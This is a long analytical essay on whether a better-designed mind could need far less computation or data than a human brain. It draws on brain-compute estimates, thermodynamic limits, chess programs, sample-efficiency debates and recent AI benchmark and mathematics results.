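We can use forecasts of political and economic events to study how close people are to these limits. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

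Suppose that an event has probability p, given all the information available at the time, and a forecaster says f. Her average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Better reasoning can reduce the second part to zero, but it can't affect the first. If p is 80%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average, and someone who says 70% averages 0.17.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that skilled people are already close to the limit of how accurately anyone can forecast events such as elections. Computers far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal in that game, but they think most of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance. They predict that AI won't forecast such events meaningfully better than trained people, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software.

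This is hard to test mainly because nobody knows p. A score of 0.08 could belong to a perfect forecaster whose questions each had a 91% probable answer, or to a mediocre one whose questions had nearly certain answers. So we have to look for someone or something that does better with the same information.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing comparison of human and language model forecasts called ForecastBench. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

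Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI and the superforecasters to end up with similar accuracy, so AI merely catching up would be consistent with their view. A large and lasting AI lead would refute it, provided that the AI had no information that the people lacked.

A smaller advantage could also be informative. If averaging a machine's forecasts with the superforecasters' reliably gives better scores than either set alone, both sets must have had room for improvement, because averaging a perfect forecast with another one can't improve it.

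## How much computation the brain uses and whether a better design would need less

A better-designed mind might forecast elections as well as the best human forecasters with far less computation, even if nobody can forecast them much better. To estimate how much less, we need to know how much computation a brain does.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most imitates the signals between cells, and its main step multiplies three numbers:

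FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second from each neuron | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The third number is the least certain. Artificial neural networks use about one FLOP per connection, but a real synapse's response also depends on how recently it was active. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter thought this might not add much computation, because a synapse probably stores very little about its recent past. He called a budget of 100 FLOP "pretty pessimistic".

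A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons, which again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range. The brain also uses slower chemical signals, which may matter for thinking but probably need little extra computation.

Carlsmith checked this range against other methods. One is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up. A neural network can sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories with about 10^9 FLOP, and people recognise about ten images per second, so matching them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does this job and how much better people are at it. He describes these guesses as "very made-up".

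| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Image recognition, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, imitated by neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10^21. The estimate could be too low if single neurons do complicated calculations. It could be too high if many neurons repeat one another's work to overcome noise, since a computer could then replace a group of them with one calculation. He finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

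None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have seen only one. You can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but this doesn't tell you how few a better engineer would need.

### A mind on a gaming computer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes favours the bottom of Carlsmith's range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues for best guesses of 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit.

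Byrnes's main reason is that imitating a machine takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 million cycles per second. In 2011, a programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly needed a computer that ran at 3 billion. But in the 1990s, ordinary computers running at 25 million cycles per second already played the same games well enough. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write a program that did the same thing without imitating each neuron. He suggests this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, although he admits he gives no justification for the number.

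He also estimates how much a brain remembers, starting from GPT-3, a language model from 2020:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he thinks would fit into about 100 GB after compression.
2. He guesses that it knows about 100 times as much as a person does about grammar, celebrities, insects and the other things it learned from text. The person's share is then 1 GB, or about 10^10 bits.
3. He thinks that at least 10% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores knowledge of this kind. The whole cortex would then store at most 10 GB, or about 100 billion bits.

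This is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate about the same total.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text of those books alone would take about 3 GB, and Peek could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress.

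A gaming computer with an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, can perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and read 1,000 GB of memory per second. It could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times per second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such computer could run a mind as fast and able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that programmers have already discovered how to build such a mind and have had about three years to improve it.

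I think the memory estimate is the weaker half of this argument. The card holds only 24 GB, so 100 GB would not fit. Byrnes says the correction hardly changes his view, partly because people don't search all their memories for every thought. Someone may need a hint to notice that a painting resembles a drawing she saw at school, so most of what she knows must be inactive at any moment.

One reader objected that compressing a brain's knowledge would make it much slower to use. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but uses few of them at once, while a graphics card works well only when it uses nearly all the numbers it stores at once. The reader calculated that running the brain's network would take about 100 such cards, because reading the synapses from memory takes time. Byrnes replied that a better program need not store anything for each synapse. They disagree about whether having so many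 synapses is a clumsy way to store a little knowledge or an efficient way to use it.

### A chip from 1982

Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that the mind might have poorer motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually run one on a home computer from 1995, though he thought this might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

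A fast 286 executed perhaps 2.5 million instructions per second. Even if each instruction did as much as one FLOP, Byrnes's limit would be 40 million times higher. Byrnes knows of no written justification for the claim and gives two objections to it.

A 286 chip runs about 2.5 million instructions per second. Video with 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames per second contains 9.2 million pixels per second, so the chip couldn't run even one instruction per pixel. This rules out human eyesight on a 286, but people can think with their eyes closed. If the chip did nothing else, it could run 25 instructions per pixel on a picture of 100 × 100 pixels that changed ten times per second.

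The second objection is that a 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, about 600 times less than Byrnes's original 10 GB. At about one bit per character of English, 16 MB could hold roughly 220 books of 100,000 words each. Everything a person needs to know might fit in that space, but the memory must also hold the program and its working notes. Unpacking highly compressed knowledge also takes computation, and the 286 can do little. Many home computers in 1995 also had 16 MB or less, so the objection applies to Yudkowsky's weaker claim too, although those computers could store more on a slow hard disk.

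Nobody has proved that a human-level mind can't fit on such a chip. The claim is about what a superintelligence could write, so nobody can test it directly yet.

### What evolution was selecting for

Large savings are plausible if the brain is badly designed for the tasks we now care about. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who studied human enhancement at Oxford, gave three reasons why evolution's designs might not suit us:

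- **Costs have changed.** A brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of a resting body's energy. This was expensive when food was scarce, but the same energy now costs about five cents a day as electricity.
- **Evolution had other aims.** It favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and understanding physics did little for that.
- **Some designs are out of reach.** Evolution changes a body in small steps, each of which must survive. It can't scrap a working brain and start again.

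Carlsmith lists similar limits, including the size of the skull and the unreliability of living cells.

Neurons are also slow. They fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second, while signals in a computer chip travel about a million times faster. In half a second, a brain can therefore perform only about 500 steps one after another. It has to do most of its work in parallel, including work that may turn out to be unnecessary. A faster machine can avoid some of this work because each result can determine what it calculates next. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for slow signals.

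People can also keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Someone who multiplies 47 by 83 in her head has to remember 3,760 while she works out 141, and she may take half a minute to reach 3,901. If her brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, it does 3 × 10^15 operations in that time, while a calculator needs only one. A little reliable working memory would make long chains of reasoning much easier, and providing it would take a computer almost no resources.

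Removing unneeded parts of the brain would save less. Byrnes thinks that dropping smell and other tasks irrelevant to science would roughly halve the computation. Even if nine-tenths of the brain were irrelevant, removing it would save only a factor of ten, so savings of a thousandfold or more would have to come from better methods. Byrnes is sceptical about those too, because when people propose a cleverer design for a mind, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or has a better design. He still allows for an uncertain saving because evolution has had little time to adapt brains to science.

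### Energy and the Landauer limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already close to the practical limits of physics. If so, engineers can't make huge improvements to hardware once it matches the brain.

The argument starts from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered in 1961. Suppose an adding machine replaces 2 and 3 with their sum and keeps nothing else. Nobody can tell from the 5 whether it started with 2 and 3 or with 1 and 4, so the machine has erased information. The laws of physics don't allow information simply to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings, which releases heat. Erasing one bit takes at least

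E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^−21 joules, or about 0.02 electronvolts (eV).

The brain's 20 watts could therefore power about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 7 million erasures per operation, which makes the brain look extremely wasteful. Yudkowsky has claimed that it uses about a million times more energy than it needs to.

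Cannell thinks this comparison is unfair. A switch that uses only 0.02 eV is wrong 49% of the time, and one that uses 0.1 eV is wrong 1% of the time. He thinks a reliable switch needs about 1 eV. Synapses also seem to multiply by letting a varying number of charged particles through, and he estimates that doing this to 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. Signals lose more energy along every nanometre of wire or nerve fibre. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for something its size.

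The two sides use very different minimums for one 8-bit multiplication:

| Assumption | Energy per multiplication | Power for 10^15 per second | Brain's 20 watts compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | 0.3 eV | 0.05 milliwatts | 400,000 times as much |
| Cannell's synapse | 6,000 eV | 1 watt | 20 times as much |

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics doesn't require the extra energy use Cannell describes. A machine can recover part of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and it can multiply digitally instead of counting particles. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

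Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which throw this energy away, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle waste much less of it. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on such machines, estimates that researchers have spent tens of millions of dollars on them over several decades, compared with trillions on ordinary computing.

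Other experts doubt that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. David Wolpert expects neurons to be very inefficient at sending a bit along a nerve fibre, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers could still be right even if the brain is far from Landauer's limit.

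Cannell's argument is a good explanation of why neurons are slow. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, running the brain a thousand times faster takes a thousand times as much power. He calculates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at 1,000 cycles per second would use about 10 kilowatts at a million. An animal couldn't eat enough to supply that, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for a machine would cost only a dollar an hour.

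We can also learn little from energy per operation about how many operations a good mind needs. A car that is as fuel-efficient as possible can still take a route twice as long as necessary. Several people made this point to Cannell, and he conceded that his case for the efficiency of the brain's methods is "softer and less quantitative" than his case about its hardware.

When Cannell ranks animal brains and artificial networks by the total computation they use while learning, the ranking roughly matches their abilities, from roundworms and bees to ravens and people. He infers that ability depends mainly on computation and that human brains have no special design. But mammals' brains are all built in much the same way, so comparing them can't show what a very different design would achieve. Among artificial networks, newer designs have often reached the same ability as older ones with much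 less computation.

### What chess shows

In chess, we can compare a human mind with a design better suited to the task. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with custom chess chips. In 2020 Michael Hippke, an astrophysicist, estimated how well Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played on older computers. He concluded that it could have beaten the world champion while running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer.

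Such a computer executed fewer than 100 million instructions per second, about a millionth of Byrnes's limit for the brain. The hardware had therefore been good enough for years before anyone wrote a suitable program. A comparison with Fritz, which won the computer world championship in 1995, suggests that the newer program could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computation.

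This figure leaves out the computation that went into writing the program. Stockfish's developers improved it by having versions of it play millions of test games on modern machines, which nobody had the computing power to do in 1994. A computer may therefore be capable of running a superb program long before anyone has enough computing power to find that program.

Byrnes also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". To check this, Byrnes compared a honeybee's brain, which has about a billion synapses, with a superhuman neural network for chess, which he thinks has fewer than 50 million parameters. This compares their size but not their computation, since such a network may evaluate tens of thousands of positions per second. Hippke's result supports the remark better, because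 a bee's brain performs 10^8 to 10^9 FLOP/s, at least as much as the desktop computer, assuming 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike.

Chess may exaggerate how much computation a better design could save in general. Its rules are short and completely known, so a program can try out millions of moves without error and can always determine who has won. A scientist doesn't know the rules of what she is studying and may wait months for the result of one experiment. We also notice chess because computers turned out to be good at it, but the same 1994 desktop couldn't reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

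We can see how much the choice of task matters by comparing several tasks, using Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain:

| Task | Part of the brain counted | How many times more computation the brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 47 by 83 | All of it | 3 × 10^15 |
| Playing chess at world-champion level | All of it | About a million |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Visual cortex, 1–10% | 100 to 1,000 |
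| Producing language like GPT-3's | Language areas, about 10% | 3 to 10 |

The last row is based on Byrnes's comparison of the computation GPT-3 uses to process one token with 0.3 seconds of human thought. He gets a factor of ten, but leaves out most of the computation GPT-3 would need to both read the token and learn from it. Including that reduces the factor to about three.

The savings in computation are smallest for the task that requires the most knowledge. Even the last two rows overstate the savings, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects and people understand many things better than GPT-3 did. On this evidence, a general mind probably can't reduce computation by anything close to the factor of a million that chess suggests.

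Christiano thinks it is conceivable that a mind designed for science could beat people at it, even if that mind were no more sophisticated than a crow's. He points out that people once wrongly thought chess called on all of a player's intelligence. He thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better.

### How fast programs improve

AI researchers have also reduced the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. In the discussion about the 286, Ngo cited an estimate that the computation needed to train networks to recognise images at a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 per year.

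Estimates from 2025 disagree widely about how quickly language models have become more efficient in their use of computation. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold per year. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-examined an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold per year. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or at most 1.5-fold per year. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Companies that train the largest models have therefore gained far more than someone with a single home computer.

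These estimates are about training compute. The compute needed to run a model can also fall when companies train small models on extra text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, beats GPT-3 on most standard tests. It has 22 times fewer parameters, so it needs about 22 times less computation per token. But it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and its training took more than twice as much computation.

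If the compute needed to run AI fell as fast as these estimates suggest for training, a millionfold reduction would take 34 years at 1.5-fold per year and ten years at fourfold. A millionfold is roughly the gap between Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s and a home computer from 1995. Yudkowsky guessed that closing that gap would take a hundred to a thousand years, so he evidently expects progress to slow down a great deal.

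## Whether machines that outreason people learn from less

The machines that now reason better than people in some subjects run in data centres rather than on home computers. They can still help show whether a mind that reasons better also needs fewer observations.

### Theorems for ten thousand dollars

AI systems have had their clearest successes in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, they still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they could solve problems that only top experts were expected to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 98% in September 2026 on Tier 4, the hardest level of the original FrontierMath test.

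Those problems had known answers. Open problems are a harder test, and the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 it tried. The system writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It spent a few hundred dollars on each problem it solved. If it spent $300 on every problem it tried, each success cost about $12,000 once the failures are included.

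In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), at a cost of at most about $10,000 per solution, counting its attempts on all 68. The other four solved none. According to Epoch AI, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 between them by 29 October 2026.

AI companies have announced much greater successes without this kind of accounting. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked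 without AI, had been sharing his own unfinished proof with other mathematicians for months. In December, Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reported AI proofs of two more old conjectures. We don't know how many other problems the companies tried. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing the number or cost of its failures.

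One of these claims affects the theory of learning with little computation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. If the disproof is correct, it weakens the assumption that Blanc and colleagues used to prove a gap between fast learners and learners with unlimited computation. It wouldn't provide a fast method for solving the puzzles, because a method can be faster than exponential and still too slow to be practical.

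None of these results shows that machines learn from fewer observations than people do. Every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already have, so a logically omniscient reasoner would know them all without observing anything. We have to look at how the machines acquired their abilities to see how much data they need.

### A childhood and a training run

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Samuel Knoche, who disputes Patel's conclusions, puts the figure for a 12-year-old at about 100 million in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*. His list of training sets includes 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which are 150,000 and 400,000 times the child's total, counting each token as a word. Knoche describes the gap as roughly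 four orders of magnitude, but his figures give more than five.

Machines also use more computation to learn. A brain that performs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP in 32 years (10^9 seconds). Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 to 5,000 times as much.

The gap in data is much larger than the gap in computation, so a person does more computation per word than a language model does. By the age of 18, a brain has performed 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP and encountered 200 million words, which is at least 3 × 10^14 FLOP per word. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the person does at least a hundred times as much. Most of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and other things besides language, but the difference fits the hidden-rule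 puzzle, where a learner who calculates more needs fewer examples.

In June 2026, Patel and Knoche drew opposite conclusions from figures like these. Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than today's models. Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons between educated people and machines that start from nothing. He attributes the gap mainly to people's prior knowledge, sensory input, brain size and ability to learn by imagining.

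### A game without familiar objects

Adults who sit down to a new video game already know a great deal about it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a game in which the player has to pick up a key and take it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then changed how things looked without changing the layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions:

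| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangerous things looked pleasant, and useful things dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders all looked different from one another | 7.6 minutes |
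| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues disappeared together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people explored almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with three times in the original. Many gave up, and the researchers had to more than double the pay to keep people playing. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate how hard the game was.

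The researchers also tried a learning program on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when its appearance gave no clues. The program took about 4 million either way, because it had no expectations based on how the game looked. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, a regularity its network was designed to exploit.

In this smaller game, disguising the objects reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every clue slowed people as much here as in the larger game, they would need about 33,000 actions and would still have about a 120-fold advantage. Some of this remaining advantage must also come from experience, since players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The experiment therefore shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but not that people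 and the program would learn equally fast if both started from nothing.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the robot should reach the princess, and went straight to her. This ended the game before they could find rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a genome can hold

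Some of what people know comes from childhood, and some may come from evolution. If evolution has trained the brain for hundreds of millions of years, it is unfair to count only what a person sees in one lifetime.

Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain a trained mind. He puts it at 3 GB, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome would actually fit into 0.75 GB, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four possible letters, which takes two bits to store.

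This shows that people can't have inherited a finished set of connections. But a short message can reduce the data a learner needs by much more than the message's own length. In the hidden-rule puzzle, a hint that exactly ten of the 1,000 positions matter takes about ten bits to state, and it reduces the evidence an ideal reasoner needs from 1,000 bits to 78.

Knoche describes an experiment with language models that illustrates the same point. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns, generated by applying randomly chosen rules to grids of cells. The patterns contained no facts about the world, and a short program could produce them, so they held very little information. Even so, the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation, though this is far less than a thousandfold gain.

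Patel suggests that evolution supplied good goals and settings for learning. If so, part of the human advantage comes from how the brain learns, which engineers could in principle copy.

He also argues that a head start can't explain why models need so much data to learn each further skill. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single kind of office work, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Knoche answers that a language model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the instructions once. Both are right, but about different kinds of learning. The training that requires so many examples changes the model's parameters, so its effects last. What a model picks up from instructions during a conversation doesn't change them, so it is gone in the next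 conversation unless somebody supplies the instructions again.

### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software switched on. Knoche counters that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, distances and other people.

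Counting those years doesn't remove the gap. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day since birth has about 93,000 hours of experience. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for 70 times as long and Tesla's about 3,600 times as long.

Byrnes accepts that comparing 20 or 30 hours with billions of miles is unfair, and proposes a fairer test. Researchers could give any known general learning method the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, and then 30 hours of practice in a real car. He says that no existing method would produce a driver as good as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

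Knoche thinks the car's small computer is a large part of the explanation. Tesla's computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, whereas the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If he means two years of continuous driving, the machine would still get hundreds of times more practice than the teenager.

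### Sight and touch

A child also learns the word "dog" while looking at a dog. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, which adds up to about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12. That is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

Byrnes points out that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as others except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. If visual input were what made people intelligent, they should be much less so. Patel adds that deaf people who learn language from signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop general intelligence.

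A deafblind child still learns about objects through touch and movement, so these cases don't prove that words alone are enough. But touch provides relatively little data. Byrnes recalls that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of the data the senses send to the brain, though he hasn't checked the figure. By Knoche's estimates, the remaining half a percent would be less than a tenth of the information in the text.

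Sensory data are also repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason and notes that fairly small networks can learn to handle images. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what children see should also count the images companies use to train their models. Sight probably helps children learn words, but it seems unable to explain most of the gap, which remains in blind people.

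### Larger brains

Larger models learn more from each piece of data. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion or so parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about 15 times as large as the model.

But as *Scaling Hypothesis 2* objects, the Chinchilla formula implies that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

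*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way around the limit, but offers no experiment to support it. The formula describes models trained in the usual way, and the brain may learn differently. The essay suggests training enormous networks on small, varied, carefully selected datasets, with unusually large parameter changes at each step. Such a network might perform badly for most of its training and then find solutions that generalize as well as people's do.

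The same essay mentions a difficulty for any explanation based on size. Children who lose half their brain early in life can develop surprisingly well. If people learned from so little data mainly because they have so many synapses, these children should need far more experience than others.

### Practice in the imagination

A chess player can learn from a game by thinking about what would have happened if she had moved differently. Some programs do the same by learning to predict how each action will change a game, then practising in the games they predict.

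One of these programs, EfficientZero V2 (2024), learned to play 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play on each. Researchers score such programs on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. Its median score was 1.29 and its average was 2.43. The average is higher because the program did extremely well on a few games. It did better than the tester on 15 of the 26 and far worse on some of the others:

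| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

It won mostly at games that reward quick reactions with frequent points. It lost at games where a player has to explore a maze or do many things correctly before scoring any points. In those games, it helps to know beforehand what a key or a door is for.

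Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it. It built a simulator from 2,500 hours of recordings and practised there. Earlier programs that imitated people's recorded actions did substantially worse, even with 100 times as much data.

Knoche concludes that language models would need much less real experience if they could practise this way too. Byrnes doubts that this would make them more like people. His example is AlphaZero, which played itself 40 million times. Even if the program could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns.

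A person couldn't imagine that many games. Someone who did nothing else from birth to age 18 would have 14 seconds for each. People also can't pay attention to the world while they replay a memory, so imagined practice takes the place of new observations. One reader suggested that the brain might run much faster simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes found this implausible.

Imagined practice is therefore another way to learn from less data by computing more. It helps an engineer who has few real examples and a large computer, but people seem to manage with far less of it.

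### Language from a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge tests more directly what a network can learn from as many words as a child hears. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words. After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning models had beaten models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and understanding short passages, so they don't show that a model could learn to prove theorems from so little text. The results do suggest that learning grammar takes only a small part of the text companies use, and that most of it goes towards knowledge and other skills.

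Many entrants ordered the text from easy to difficult. According to Knoche, this made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because adults give them simple sentences first.

Children can also choose what to learn, whereas a model in ordinary training reads whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing could save an enormous amount of data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* casts doubt on this, because children often choose badly. They may watch the same video hundreds of times or press buttons almost at random.

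### Counting moves

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 test to measure how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar situation. The test consists of games on a grid of coloured squares, with no words, numbers or instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each person had at most 30 minutes per game, *VISTA* (2026) adds. For every level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. A machine that completes the level in a actions scores

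(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If people take 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and a machine that doesn't finish every level of a game can't get full marks for it. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%. The foundation expected machines to go on needing many more actions than people, even after they learned to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra refuted this in September. The results depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

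| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older model scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how the same features tripled an earlier model's score.

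Astra had the same training in both cases, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from how much of its earlier thinking it could use. A player who works out a rule and then forgets it must gather the same evidence again. On the Standard harness, more reasoning also made the test cheaper, presumably because better-planned moves led to shorter games.

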